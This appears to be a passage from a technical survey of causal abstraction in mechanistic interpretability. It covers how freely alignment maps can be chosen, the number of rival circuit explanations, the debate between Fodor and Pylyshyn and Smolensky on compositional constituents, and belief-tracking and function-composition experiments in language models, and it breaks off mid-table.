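Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept even permissive translations as genuine implementation. They think our reluctance to say that this circuit follows the algorithm is a judgement that the algorithm explains the circuit badly. A good explanation should predict what a system will do in new cases, and an algorithm is more likely to do so if its variables correspond to something intrinsic to how the system works.

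They make a similar argument about what internal states represent. For a state to represent that two faces have the same expression, it must carry information about this, the system must use that information, and it must be possible for the state to be wrong. The last condition causes trouble if a network matches the simple algorithm on every input but one. A more complicated algorithm, with an exception built in for that input, would match the network perfectly and leave no error to explain. We can say that the network misrepresents the input only if we prefer the simpler algorithm, even though it is less accurate.

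One reason to prefer it is that it lets us make predictions. A child who uses the simple algorithm to solve hierarchical equality with shapes and faces, and who can tell an up arrow from a down arrow, should also be able to solve it with arrows. If the child failed, we would conclude that the state we had found represented sameness only within some narrower range of things.

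## How much does a successful match with an algorithm prove?

If a network responds to every interchange intervention just as an algorithm does, that is evidence that the network works the way the algorithm does. The strength of that evidence depends on how freely the researcher could choose the alignment map, which rival explanations they tried and which inputs they used. A network can respond exactly like an algorithm without having separate parts for the algorithm's separate steps.

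### Alignment maps without limits

DAS searches for an alignment map among rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* drops this restriction and allows any reversible map from a layer's activations to a new set of coordinates. It then proves that every algorithm for a task matches every network that solves the task, given five assumptions:

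1. One could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and digital images.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the network give that answer without a tie.
4. The network has room to give each of the algorithm's variables its own coordinate, in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
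5. The network gives the right answer on every input.

The match covers interventions that insert values from other runs, which is the kind researchers normally use.

The proof builds a map that does all the work itself. Number the inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, and let $h^{(n)}$ be the layer's activations on input $n$. These vectors are all different, by assumption 2, so a map can give them the new coordinates

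$$\phi(h^{(n)}) = (n, n)$$

Either coordinate now identifies the input, so it fixes the value of every variable in the algorithm. Let the first coordinate stand for the algorithm's intermediate variable. If the base is input 2 and the source is input 5, swapping the first coordinate gives $(5, 2)$. No ordinary run produces this pair, so we can choose which activations it stands for. The algorithm's answer after the swap depends only on the two inputs. If that answer is "yes", we assign $(5, 2)$ to some unused activations that make the network answer "yes", which exist by assumption 3. We do the same for every other mixed pair. There are always enough unused activations, because a clear answer stays the same when the activations change slightly, so each answer has a whole region of activations to choose from.

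The resulting match is perfect because the map contains a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* itself calls this extreme overfitting.

Most of the assumptions are realistic. The same paper proves that a transformer with random initial weights satisfies assumption 2 with probability one, if its numbers have unlimited precision. Other networks can violate it, because ReLU can erase the difference between two inputs. Assumption 3 can fail if a language model's last layer is too narrow to make every token in its vocabulary the top prediction, but this seems rare in practice.

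### Matching networks that can't do the task

A theorem that certain maps exist doesn't show that training would find them. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* therefore used a reversible neural network as the alignment map and trained it the same way DAS trains a rotation. On hierarchical equality, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer than in the first, as in the original study. With the non-linear map, IIA was nearly perfect in all three layers. The two equalities had seemed to be lost in later layers because rotations couldn't isolate them there. The most complex maps also scored over 80% on networks with random weights, where chance is about 50%.

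For one algorithm, which starts by copying the first object, IIA stayed at about 50% with every type of map, although further tests suggested that the activations still contained that object. The researchers attribute the low IIA to the limited size of their map. The theorem's maps may therefore be hard to learn in some cases.

They also tested Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters on indirect object identification. The algorithm has one intermediate variable, which records whether the names follow the pattern ABAB ("A and B … A gave to", so the answer is B) or ABBA. The two smallest models never learn this task, but non-linear maps could align the algorithm with every model, including those two. In untrained models of every size, IIA reached 100%. An untrained model can't identify indirect objects in ordinary runs, so the right answers must have come from the map.

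The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000. An eight-layer map had nearly perfect IIA throughout training, even before the first step. Maps with one or two layers reached that level only later in training, and the IIA of linear maps rose roughly in line with the model's own accuracy.

### What would justify a restriction?

Allowing only simple maps, such as linear ones, blocks the theorem's construction, because a rotation can't send each mixed pair wherever we like. But researchers then need some reason to believe that the network stores the variable linearly, and there is evidence that recurrent networks, for example, store sequences in non-linear ways. The dilemma in the paper's title is that a linear search may miss a variable stored non-linearly, while a more flexible search may find a variable that the network doesn't use. A search that assumes linear storage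 also can't independently test whether storage is linear.

The results for the largest Pythia model seem to favour linear maps, since their IIA followed the model's ability. The researchers share this intuition but say they can't justify it formally. The IIA of linear maps was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so linear maps too may have learned part of the task. Researchers who use probes had the same argument years earlier about how complex a probe should be and never settled it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* recommends linear maps when there is independent reason to expect linear storage, and otherwise some trade-off between a map's accuracy and its complexity.

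Success on new kinds of input gives a better reason to trust a map. Success on new examples of the same kind is not enough, because the non-linear maps achieved that too. When the test sentences used different names from the training sentences, the non-linear map's IIA was low. The month experiments described earlier passed a harder test, because directions that DAS found in one task changed the answers in another task as predicted.

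A second check is to repeat the test on an untrained network, as the original DAS experiments did. A high IIA means little if the same type of map also achieves it on a network with random weights. Researchers can run both checks without first deciding how networks store information. If a match passes both, the map alone probably didn't produce it, but other algorithms might pass too.

### Counting the explanations that pass

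In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough to search exhaustively so they could count how many explanations pass the usual tests. Their main example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each and one output. It computes XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of the inputs is 1.

They searched in two ways. In the first, they removed parts of the network and checked whether the rest still computed XOR. They found 85 circuits that did so perfectly. They then tried to interpret every neuron in each circuit as a logic gate, by dividing its activations into those that mean 0 and those that mean 1. An interpretation was valid if each neuron's label followed from the labels of the neurons feeding into it.

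A single neuron can have several such interpretations. If a neuron outputs $x_1 + x_2$, its activation is 0, 1, 1 and 2 on the four possible inputs. Putting the cutoff between 0 and 1 makes it an OR gate, and putting it between 1 and 2 makes it an AND gate. Later neurons rule out some of these choices, but many remain. The circuits had an average of 535.8 valid interpretations, or 45,543 in total.

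In the second search, Méloux and colleagues started from algorithms. XOR can be written as many formulas, such as "at least one but not both" and "the first without the second, or the second without the first". For two candidate formulas, they looked for neurons that matched the intermediate gates under interchange interventions. Both formulas had a perfect IIA, and there were 159 ways in total to map them onto the network.

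As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations per network rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of mappings of algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. Fewer than 2% of networks had exactly one mapping, and none had exactly one circuit interpretation. Networks that had to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, perhaps because they had less spare capacity, but the decline levelled off after four gates.

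Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They could search only its last few layers, where they found 3,209 valid circuits. Any valid circuit in the earlier layers could connect to any of these, so the whole network has either no valid circuits or at least 3,209.

The disagreement is somewhat smaller than these totals suggest, because a circuit and the same circuit with one harmless extra connection count as two. The first search also relied on ordinary inputs, so interchange interventions might eliminate many of the 45,543 interpretations. They can't eliminate the 159 mappings, which had already passed that test. Preferring the simplest explanation still left more than one candidate, and Méloux and colleagues doubt that one extra neuron is enough reason to reject a completely different account.

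### Does an explanation have to be unique?

One reply is that an explanation only has to be useful. Méloux and colleagues note that one may be good enough if it predicts what a network does and helps people control it. They compare this to classical mechanics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations describe a system in different terms but make the same predictions.

The comparison fits only when the rival explanations agree about everything the user wants to know. The two versions of mechanics agree about every experiment, but two explanations of a network may agree about its normal behaviour and differ about what happens when someone disables a particular neuron. If an engineer knows about only one of the circuits that can produce a behaviour, disabling that circuit may not remove the behaviour, as with the backup heads in GPT-2.

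Joshi and colleagues raise a related objection to judging interpretability research by its success on practical test tasks. Success on such a task supports a wider conclusion only if it rules out explanations that would work on that task but fail elsewhere. For example, probes built on sparse-autoencoder features have failed when the data changed, because the original data did not determine which features would carry over.

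Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, agree that a match with an algorithm is necessary but not sufficient for a network to implement it. They ask instead whether two networks work in the same way, without naming the algorithm. Their method changes parts of a network that don't seem to matter for the task, to produce variants that should share its algorithm. It then checks whether each variant's representations are closer to the original network's or the other network's. The score is near 1 if the variants are equally likely to be closer to either, and near 0 if they are always closer to the original.

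Sun and Toneva first tested this on 600 transformers that check whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They had built these models to follow six known algorithms, four based on sorting and two on counting. Scores averaged 0.43 among the sorting models and 0.01 between sorting and counting models. They then compared GPT-2 and Pythia models on indirect object identification, for which earlier studies had found different circuits in the two families. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them.

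This method could save work, since a researcher might study a small model and apply the results to a larger one that works the same way. But the earlier problems still apply. The method measures how well a linear map can turn one network's representations into the other's, so it favours linear storage. In the language models, the researchers also had to know which components were outside the circuit, which is uncertain if a network has many valid circuits.

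### When two inputs are always equal

Limited inputs can make a wrong explanation pass even if we know exactly how the network works. A 2026 forum post, *Small foundational puzzle for causal theories of mechanistic interpretability*, makes this argument with a very small causal model. A simple version has two inputs, an intermediate variable $z$ and an output $y$:

$$z = x_1, \qquad y = z$$

The second input, $x_2$, does nothing. Now suppose that the only possible inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1), and consider an algorithm with a single input $x^*$:

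$$z^* = x^*, \qquad y^* = z^*$$

The natural alignment matches $x^*$ with $x_1$. But suppose we match it with $x_2$ instead, and match $z^*$ with $z$ and $y^*$ with $y$.

| Input | Intervention | Network's output | Algorithm's output |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | None | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | None | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 0) | Set $z$ to 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 1) | Set $z$ to 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1), not permitted | None | 0 | 1 |

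The network and the algorithm agree in every permitted case, so the algorithm is a valid abstraction. But under this alignment, the algorithm attributes the output to $x_2$, which has no effect.

According to the post, this matters even if the inputs are always equal and the two models therefore behave identically, because the purpose of looking inside a network is to learn how it computes its answers, partly to predict what it will do with new inputs. An explanation that credits $x_2$ gets that computation wrong, and so it makes the wrong prediction for (0, 1).

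In the comments, one reader argued that any abstraction can fail on new inputs, because for any finite set of inputs one can construct a model that fits the algorithm on all of them and departs from it on the next. The post's author agreed, but said the main issue was that the algorithm misdescribes the network even on (0, 0) and (1, 1), rather than that it fails to generalise. On this view, the failure on (0, 1) only reveals the existing mistake.

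Another reader suggested adding an explicit condition, "$x_1 = x_2$", to the explanation. Models sometimes learn mechanisms that work on typical inputs but fail on unusual ones, and researchers need to be able to explain these too. The author agreed that the condition would make the algorithm's predictions correct, but not that it would make the algorithm a good explanation.

Both points seem right. Stating the condition shows readers where the explanation stops being reliable, but it doesn't correct the claim about $x_2$. To correct it, we have to allow more interventions. On the input (1, 1), setting $x_1$ to 0 changes the output and setting $x_2$ to 0 does not, so the output depends on $x_1$ alone. The test missed this because it intervened only on the intermediate variable.

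Setting the two inputs separately creates a combination that never occurs naturally, which can be misleading in a large network. Finding real inputs that separate the two explanations is safer. For subject–verb agreement, for example, some test sentences should have a subject and a nearest noun that differ in number.

### Matching the whole but not the parts

A network can also match an algorithm under every relevant intervention without having the same structure. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) uses the string diagrams described earlier to distinguish two levels of agreement. At the level of queries, the two models must produce matching results, for example matching outputs for a given input when certain variables are set to chosen values. The usual definition of causal abstraction requires this level of agreement.

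A mechanism-level abstraction also requires each mechanism in the algorithm to correspond to a diagram of mechanisms in the network. Joining these diagrams the way the algorithm joins its mechanisms must reproduce the network's own diagram for each query.

One of their examples satisfies both requirements. In the detailed model, 99 people vote on a petition after a campaign runs two advertisements. The simpler model divides them into three groups of 33 and records only how many people in each group vote yes and whether the petition passes. The mechanism for a group corresponds to the mechanisms of its 33 members placed side by side. No voter belongs to two groups, so the three diagrams don't overlap.

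In another example, the two levels can differ. The variable names below follow Lorenz and Tull, and simple functions make the example concrete.

| Network | Algorithm |
|---|---|
| $Z = 2W$ | |
| $X = Z + 1$ | $X = 2W + 1$ |
| $Y = Z - 1$ | $Y = 2W - 1$ |

The algorithm and the network agree for any value of $W$, and after any intervention on $X$ or $Y$. But the network computes both $X$ and $Y$ from the same intermediate step, $Z$. The algorithm has no $Z$ and uses a separate mechanism for each variable.

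To say when such sharing is a problem, let $\pi(V)$ be the network variables that stand for the algorithm's variable $V$. Let $\alpha(V)$ contain every network variable with a path to $\pi(V)$ that avoids the counterparts of $V$'s parents, along with $\pi(V)$ itself. Roughly, $\alpha(V)$ is the machinery that computes $V$ from its parents. Lorenz and Tull define a strict and a weak condition, which must hold for every pair of different variables $U$ and $V$ in the algorithm:

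$$\text{strict: } \alpha(U) \cap \alpha(V) = \varnothing, \qquad \text{weak: } \alpha(U) \cap \pi(V) = \varnothing$$

Under the strict condition, no two variables can share any machinery. Under the weak one, they can share unnamed intermediate steps, but the machinery for one variable can't contain the counterpart of another. In the example, $\alpha(X) = \{X, Z\}$ and $\alpha(Y) = \{Y, Z\}$ overlap at $Z$, so the strict condition fails and the weak one holds.

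Lorenz and Tull prove that an abstraction at the level of queries extends to mechanisms exactly when it meets the condition appropriate to the kind of model. For models that may involve chance, that is the strict condition. For deterministic models such as neural networks, they consider the weak condition natural, because we can redraw the diagram with two copies of $Z$, one for $X$ and one for $Y$, that always agree. If $Z$ were random, the copies could differ.

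Even a deterministic network can fail the weak condition if it has paths that cancel. Suppose the algorithm is $X = W$ and $Y = W$, and the network computes

$$Y = W, \qquad h_1 = Y, \qquad h_2 = Y, \qquad X = W + h_1 - h_2$$

Setting $Y$ to any value leaves $X$ equal to $W$, so the network gives the same answer as the algorithm to every query. But a path runs from $Y$ through $h_1$ to $X$ without passing through $W$. This puts $Y$ in $\alpha(X)$, and the network has no separate diagram for computing $X$.

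Whether this matters depends on what the explanation is for. Agreement on queries is enough to predict what happens when someone sets $W$, $X$ or $Y$, but not enough for editing the network. Changing $Z = 2W$ to $Z = 3W$ to alter $X$ would also alter $Y$, which can't be predicted from the algorithm. In the network with cancelling paths, deleting $h_2$ would make $X$ depend on $Y$. The strict condition is therefore useful for editing, even in a deterministic network.

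The stronger kind of abstraction also helps anyone who wants to draw causal conclusions from structure. Lorenz and Tull show that one can define the version with the strict condition without mentioning interventions. If every mechanism matches its own diagram and the diagrams fit together correctly, agreement under interventions follows. Checking this still requires knowing what each mechanism computes, not just how the mechanisms are connected. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all abstractions that matter in practice meet even the weak condition.

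### Stating the claim in full

Joshi and colleagues propose that whenever researchers make a claim about a network's internals, they specify the estimand (the exact quantity that would answer the question), the class of interventions that the claim covers, and the equivalence class (all the explanations that fit the evidence equally well).

They illustrate the last idea with two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. The filings look and weigh the same, but a magnet reveals the difference. Similarly, which explanations an experiment rules out depends on which interventions the researcher could perform.

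In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers, Joshi and colleagues found that readers could interpret about half of the claims as stronger than the evidence supported. For instance, some papers reported a patching result and then referred to "the circuit" for a behaviour, which suggests there is only one. Joshi and colleagues attribute this mostly to the field's unsettled vocabulary, not to unreliable experiments. Their count is rough because it depends on how strongly one reads verbs such as "encodes".

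Researchers can tolerate more rival explanations for some purposes than for others. According to Joshi and colleagues, steering a model may only require finding the group of directions that carries a concept, while editing a particular piece of knowledge requires separating the individual elements. Méloux and colleagues listed every remaining rival, which is possible only for very small networks. For larger ones, researchers can usually still describe the kinds of rivals they have not ruled out, such as variables that a linear map can't isolate or algorithms that differ from the proposed one only on untested inputs.

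A full statement of the original hierarchical equality result would give the IIA for the algorithm with both equalities. It would also specify that the interventions were swaps between random inputs using a learned rotation, and that non-linear maps had not been tested. That statement would still have held after the later experiments, unlike the claim that the network loses the equalities by its third layer.

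## Do the parts of a compositional representation have causal effects of their own?

An interchange intervention tests whether part of a network's activations behaves like a variable in an algorithm. Decades before anyone could run such tests on language models, philosophers and cognitive scientists argued about a similar question. If a vector represents the thought that John loves Mary, does the part that stands for John affect what the network does next, or do only the individual activations have effects?

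### Constituents as literal parts

The dispute began in 1988 with *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*, in which Fodor and Pylyshyn argued against connectionism, the view that the mind is a neural network. They defended the "classical" view that the mind works on structured symbols, as a digital computer does.

They define a classical system by two conditions. First, its complex representations have constituents, and the meaning of the whole depends on what the constituents mean and how they fit together. Second, its processes respond to this structure. For example, a single rule could turn any expression of the form "P and Q" into P, however long P and Q are.

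Fodor and Pylyshyn compare two machines that infer A from "A and B". The classical machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. On this tape, "A and B" literally contains "A". The connectionist machine has a node labelled "A and B" that excites another node labelled "A". Only the label contains "A", and changing the labels would not change what the machine does. Spreading each node over many neurons wouldn't give it constituents, because the parts of a representation are constituents only if they also stand for something.

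They also claim that, in a classical system, the physical counterparts of the symbols, together with their arrangement, cause the system's behaviour. A machine that stored structured expressions but ran without using their structure would not be classical.

Fodor and Pylyshyn's main argument is that thought is systematic. Anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John". A tourist who had memorised a phrase book might know one sentence without the other, but a native speaker never does. We would expect this if the two thoughts have the same constituents and the same processes work on both. If each thought were a separate node, the two abilities would have no reason to go together. Fodor and Pylyshyn conclude that the mind is not a connectionist network at the level of its representations, though they accept that a network could implement a classical system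 at a lower level.

### Binding fillers to roles

In reply, Smolensky (1990), in *Tensor Product Variable Binding and the Representation of Symbolic Structures*, showed how a network can represent structure without reserving separate units for each constituent. He treats a structure as a set of roles, such as subject and object, each with a filler. Every role and every filler has its own vector. To bind a filler to a role, the network multiplies each entry of one vector by each entry of the other, which gives a grid of numbers called a tensor product. Adding up the grids for all the bindings gives the representation of the whole:

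$$T = \sum_i f_i\, r_i^{\top}$$

Let John be (1, 0) and Mary (0, 1), and let the subject role be (1, 0) and the object role (0, 1). Leaving out the verb, which would need its own role and filler, "John loves Mary" becomes

$$\begin{pmatrix}1\\0\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}1&0\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}0\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}1&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

and "Mary loves John" becomes the same matrix with its columns swapped:

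$$\begin{pmatrix}0&1\\1&0\end{pmatrix}$$

Without the binding step, adding the vectors for John and Mary would give (1, 1) for both sentences.

Multiplying the matrix by a role vector recovers that role's filler. For "John loves Mary", multiplying by the subject vector gives (1, 0), the vector for John, and multiplying by the object vector gives (0, 1), the vector for Mary.

This method is exact only if the role vectors are at right angles. Suppose the object role were (0.6, 0.8) instead. The matrix for "John loves Mary" would then have rows (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8), and multiplying it by the subject vector would give (1, 0.6), which is John plus 0.6 of Mary. Smolensky proves that the size of this error depends on the angle between the roles and on their relative lengths. He also proves that an exact method exists as long as no role vector is a weighted sum of the others. The network multiplies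 the matrix by a different vector, whose dot product is 1 with the intended role and 0 with every other role. For the subject role in this example, that vector is (1, −0.75), and multiplying by it gives (1, 0), which is John.

Some structures remain ambiguous even when their parts can be recovered exactly. If a network adds the matrices for "John loves Mary" and "Bill loves Sue", the sum contains two subjects and two objects but doesn't show who loves whom, because the matrices for "John loves Sue" and "Bill loves Mary" have the same sum. Smolensky shows that different roles can prevent this. If John's role is "comes before Mary" instead of "comes first", the two sums are different.

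### Constituents that no unit shows

In *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1991, first published in 1990), Fodor and McLaughlin presented connectionists with a dilemma. If connectionism can't explain systematicity, it is an inadequate basis for a theory of cognition. If it explains systematicity through processes that respond to constituents, it is at best an account of how the brain implements a classical system. Smolensky had hoped tensor products would avoid both outcomes.

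Fodor and McLaughlin objected that a tensor product's constituents can't cause anything because they are not really there. A classical constituent is present whenever the whole is. Writing "A and B", for example, requires writing "A". But a tensor product can be active when the vectors for its constituents are not active anywhere in the network.

This objection doesn't apply to the identity matrix above, where each role has its own column and the filler is visible in it. It is much stronger when the vectors are spread over several units. Let John be (1, 1) and Mary (1, −1), and use the same two vectors for subject and object. "John loves Mary" is now

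$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&1\end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix}1&-1\\-1&1\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&2\end{pmatrix}$$

On its own, the binding of John to the subject role would set all four units to 1, but the other binding cancels it in two of them, leaving them at 0. The final pattern also doesn't determine its constituents, because the same matrix is the sum of (2, 0) bound to the role (1, 0) and (0, 2) bound to the role (0, 1).

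Smolensky replies to the charge of mere implementation that symbolic descriptions of a network are useful but only approximate. He expects networks to process a sentence's structure by satisfying many soft constraints in parallel rather than by applying symbolic rules one after another, and he thinks symbol manipulation can only approximate this. According to Fodor's summary in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity (Continued)* (1997), Smolensky later held that the vectors encode classical trees, whose structure explains compositionality without causing anything. Fodor rejected this as well. If the trees have no effects, it is hard to see how their structure could explain why people think as they do.

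Guarini defends Smolensky in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, arguing that connectionists can explain systematicity without implementing a classical system. *Connectionist Languages of Thought* takes a middle position. It argues that Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument fails, but that tensor products and other supposed counterexamples don't refute its conclusion.

Causal abstraction suggests another reply to Fodor and McLaughlin. We can describe the four units in new coordinates, as DAS does when it rotates a layer. Multiplying the matrix by each role vector and halving the result gives (1, 1) for the subject and (1, −1) for the object. These four numbers contain the same information as the four units, and in these coordinates both constituents are present whenever the whole is. But such coordinates exist for any four numbers, including ones that represent nothing. They matter only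 if later parts of the network use them, which an experiment can test.

### Replacing one constituent

To replace the filler of one role and leave the others alone, an experimenter subtracts the old binding and adds the new one:

$$T' = T + (f_{\text{new}} - f_{\text{old}})\, r^{\top}$$

If later processing responds to constituents, it should treat the result as the new combination. Suppose a later component has to identify who does the loving. One possible component recovers the subject vector, as above, and answers "John" if the vector's second entry is positive and "Mary" if it is negative. Another reads only the unit in the bottom right corner and applies the same rule to its value. In the table, a semicolon separates the rows of each matrix.

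| Representation | Units | Component that recovers the subject | Component that reads one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "John loves Mary" | (2, 0; 0, 2) | John | John |
| "Mary loves John" | (2, 0; 0, −2) | Mary | Mary |
| "John loves Mary" with John replaced by Mary | (2, 0; −2, 0) | Mary | No answer |

Both components respond correctly to the two original sentences, but after the swap, only the one that recovers the subject responds correctly to "Mary loves Mary". Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument covers this case too, since they say that anyone who has mastered English grammar must also accept "the girl loves the girl" as a sentence.

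In *Language Models Use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) ran swaps of this kind on Llama-3-70B-Instruct. In a typical story, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model must say what one of them believes a container holds, or answer "unknown" if that person has no way of knowing.

Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model gives each character, container and drink what they call an ordering ID, which marks it as the first or second of its kind. At each drink's token, the model stores the IDs of the drink, its character and its container. To answer a question, the model uses the character and container IDs to find the ID of the right drink, then uses that ID to fetch the word.

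In one test, the question in the original run was about Carla's cup, and the correct answer was "coffee", the second drink in the story. In the source story, Carla acted first and filled her cup with tea. The researchers patched the activations at the prompt's last token from the source run into the original run. From layer 56 on, this made the model answer "tea" in all 80 cases. Between layers 34 and 52, the same patch consistently made it answer "beer", which is the first drink in the original story but not the right answer to either story. At these layers, the patched activations must therefore have carried something like "the first drink", which later layers applied to the original story.

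Next, the researchers checked whether patching part of the activation vector was enough. They found the main directions in which activations varied across 500 examples and trained a mask to select some of them. Patching only the part of the vector along these directions, as DAS does, also produced "tea" in the later layers and "beer" in the earlier ones. So this part of the vector stands for something, can be replaced separately, and combines correctly with content from a different story. The mask was trained to produce the intended answers, so it could have learned to force them. But patching the whole vector involved no training and also gave "beer", so the mask can't be responsible for that result.

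In another experiment, the question paired one character with the other's container, so the model normally answered "unknown". Prakash and colleagues swapped the two characters' IDs while holding fixed the containers' IDs and the information at the drinks' tokens. The model then named a drink, as expected if it combines the character's ID with the container's. Patching whole vectors produced the same pattern of results in Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct.

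The evidence covers a narrow range of structures. Most of the stories have only two characters, so each ID has two values. Qwen appeared to use the same mechanism with three characters, but only when no character could see what the others did. When the stories specified who could see whom, none of the three models could reliably answer questions about three characters.

### Representing a pattern and using it

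If constituents explain systematicity, the same constituent has to appear in different wholes. One way to look for this is to compare a component's output vectors across inputs and see which are similar. A component that represents "opposite" should produce similar vectors for "hot → cold" and "big → small", whatever the format of the prompt.

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) compared this geometry with causal effects in four Llama and Qwen models. They used seven relations between words, including antonyms and plurals. Each prompt gave several examples of a relation in one of three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions involving another language, or multiple-choice questions. They compared each attention head's outputs for every pair of the 1,050 prompts, and gave the head a high geometry score if prompts with the same relation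 produced similar outputs regardless of format. To measure a head's causal effect, they used activation patching to insert its average output into prompts with scrambled examples, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer rose.

In all four models, none of the five best heads by geometry were among the five best by effect, and the top 20 by each score had at most four heads in common. The heads selected by the two scores were in similar layers, so depth doesn't explain the difference.

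Opiełka and colleagues then summed the outputs of the best heads of each type. They call the sum a function vector if they chose the heads by effect, and a concept vector if they chose them by geometry. They added these vectors to the residual stream on prompts that mixed examples of antonyms with examples of translation into French. Given "salty", Llama-3.1-70B normally gave 49% probability to the start of the French translation and only 2% to "sweet". The table shows the largest changes, in percentage points, after they added an antonym vector.

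| Prompts used to make the vector | Function vector | Concept vector |
|---|---|---|
| English, open-ended | "sweet" +56 | "sweet" +49 |
| French, open-ended | Starts of two French words for "sweet", +31 and +27 | "sweet" +54 |
| English, multiple-choice | Opening bracket +53 | "sweet" +35 |

The function vectors carried the language or format of their source prompts along with the relation. The concept vectors promoted the same English word each time, which is closer to how a classical constituent should behave. Across all the relations, function vectors usually had larger effects when the formats matched, while concept vectors had smaller but more consistent ones. Adding a concept vector can therefore influence the model, but this doesn't show that the model relies on those heads in ordinary runs.

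Pinier and colleagues came closer to testing this by removing heads from 17 models as they solved their pattern-completion puzzles, such as AAABAAA. They scored each head on how well its outputs represented the abstract pattern across English words, German words and symbols, and across open-ended and multiple-choice questions. They also scored each head on how much it raised the probability of the right answer. They then set heads to zero in order of each score and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads.

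Removing the heads with the largest effects lowered accuracy by up to 42.6 percentage points more than removing heads at random, with 12.5% of all heads removed. For the heads that best represented the pattern, the largest extra loss was 20.7 points, with 19.5% removed. When heads were ranked by how closely their geometry matched EEG recordings from people solving the same puzzles, the largest extra loss was 12.8 points, with 24.5% removed.

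The researchers chose the first group of heads for their effects, so removing them should do the most damage. The comparison with random heads is more informative. Removing the heads that represented the pattern did more damage than removing random heads in all 17 models, so geometry is some guide to a head's importance. However, zeroing a head removes everything it writes, so the experiment can't show that the pattern in its output is responsible for the damage. Other heads may also have compensated for the removed ones, and the random heads did not come from matching layers.

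In a further test on Llama-3.1-70B, Pinier and colleagues removed 130 heads that attend mainly to repeated symbols. The model's accuracy fell by 5.5 points, but a classifier could still identify the pattern from later heads' outputs with 100% accuracy, so those heads did not need the removed ones to represent it. A stronger test of whether the model uses this representation would be to replace only the part that stands for AAABAAA with the part for another pattern, and see whether the model completes the new one.

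### What a swap can't decide

Constituent swaps directly test Fodor and Pylyshyn's requirement that processing depend on structure. A successful swap shows that later components depend on a particular constituent, for the inputs and replacements tested. It also counters the claim that a constituent needs its own units to have effects, at least if having effects means that changing it changes something else.

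Fodor and McLaughlin could reply that the swap changes many units and that those units cause all the effects. But the same reasoning would apply to a digital computer, where changing a symbol means changing voltages. If it showed that a vector's constituents have no effects of their own, it would show the same for classical symbols. The remaining difference is that a classical symbol has its own location. Interventions can't determine whether something needs its own location to be a real cause, because the results would be the same either way.

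A successful swap doesn't refute the second half of the dilemma either. The algorithm that Prakash and colleagues found copies IDs, compares them and follows them to a stored word, much as a computer program follows a pointer to a location in memory. A defender of the classical view could say that the network implements a classical system. That reading fits less well with a result on BigToM, another set of stories about beliefs, where the model seemed to use the same kind of pointer but to represent it in very different directions of activation space. Fodor and Pylyshyn explain systematicity by saying that related thoughts have the same parts. If the parts change from one set of stories to another, that explanation works only within each set, and something else has to explain why the model can handle both.

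Fodor and McLaughlin also held that a theory has to explain why systematicity is a law of thought, not just show that some networks happen to have it. The transformer architecture alone doesn't guarantee success even on simple stories. On Prakash and colleagues' stories without visibility information, Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered 35% of questions correctly and Llama-3-70B-Instruct answered 95%. These scores don't measure systematicity directly, but they suggest that the mechanism depends on a model's size and training. Swapping constituents in a trained model can reveal such a mechanism, but it can't show why training produced it or whether training had to produce it.

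## Do networks solve compositional tasks by computing the parts separately?

A network can solve a task that has separate steps without carrying out those steps. Consider the task of adding 10 to a number and then doubling the result. Starting from 699, the obvious method computes 709 and doubles it to get 1418. A network could also double 699 to get 1398 and then add 20, or, with enough capacity, store the answer for every number. These methods agree on every input, but only the obvious one computes 709 as an intermediate value. If a network uses that method, changing the 709 to 710 should change the answer to 1420.

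Researchers have asked whether a network computes the intermediate value $f(x)$ on its way to $g(f(x))$, and whether different sets of weights handle different subtasks. The answers can differ, because a network could compute $f(x)$ and then $g(f(x))$ with the same weights, or use separate weights for two subtasks that don't feed into each other.

### Knowing both steps but not the answer

*How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) tested language models on 18 two-step tasks. One task asks for the Spanish translation of a word's antonym ("bogus" → "authentic" → "auténtico"), and another for the birth year of a film's director (*Cape Fear* → Martin Scorsese → 1942). Others involve books and authors, products and companies, arithmetic, spelling and colours. Each prompt contained ten solved examples and a new input, but no description of the two steps.

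Models often got each step right when asked about it separately but got the whole question wrong. Press and colleagues, who documented this in GPT-3 models in 2022, called it the compositionality gap:

$$\text{gap} = 1 - \frac{\text{examples with every step and the whole question right}}{\text{examples with every step right}}$$

On individual tasks, the gap for the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model ranged from 20% to 100%. Khandelwal and Pavlick compared a wider range of models on four of the tasks:

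| Model | Gap | Compared with | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
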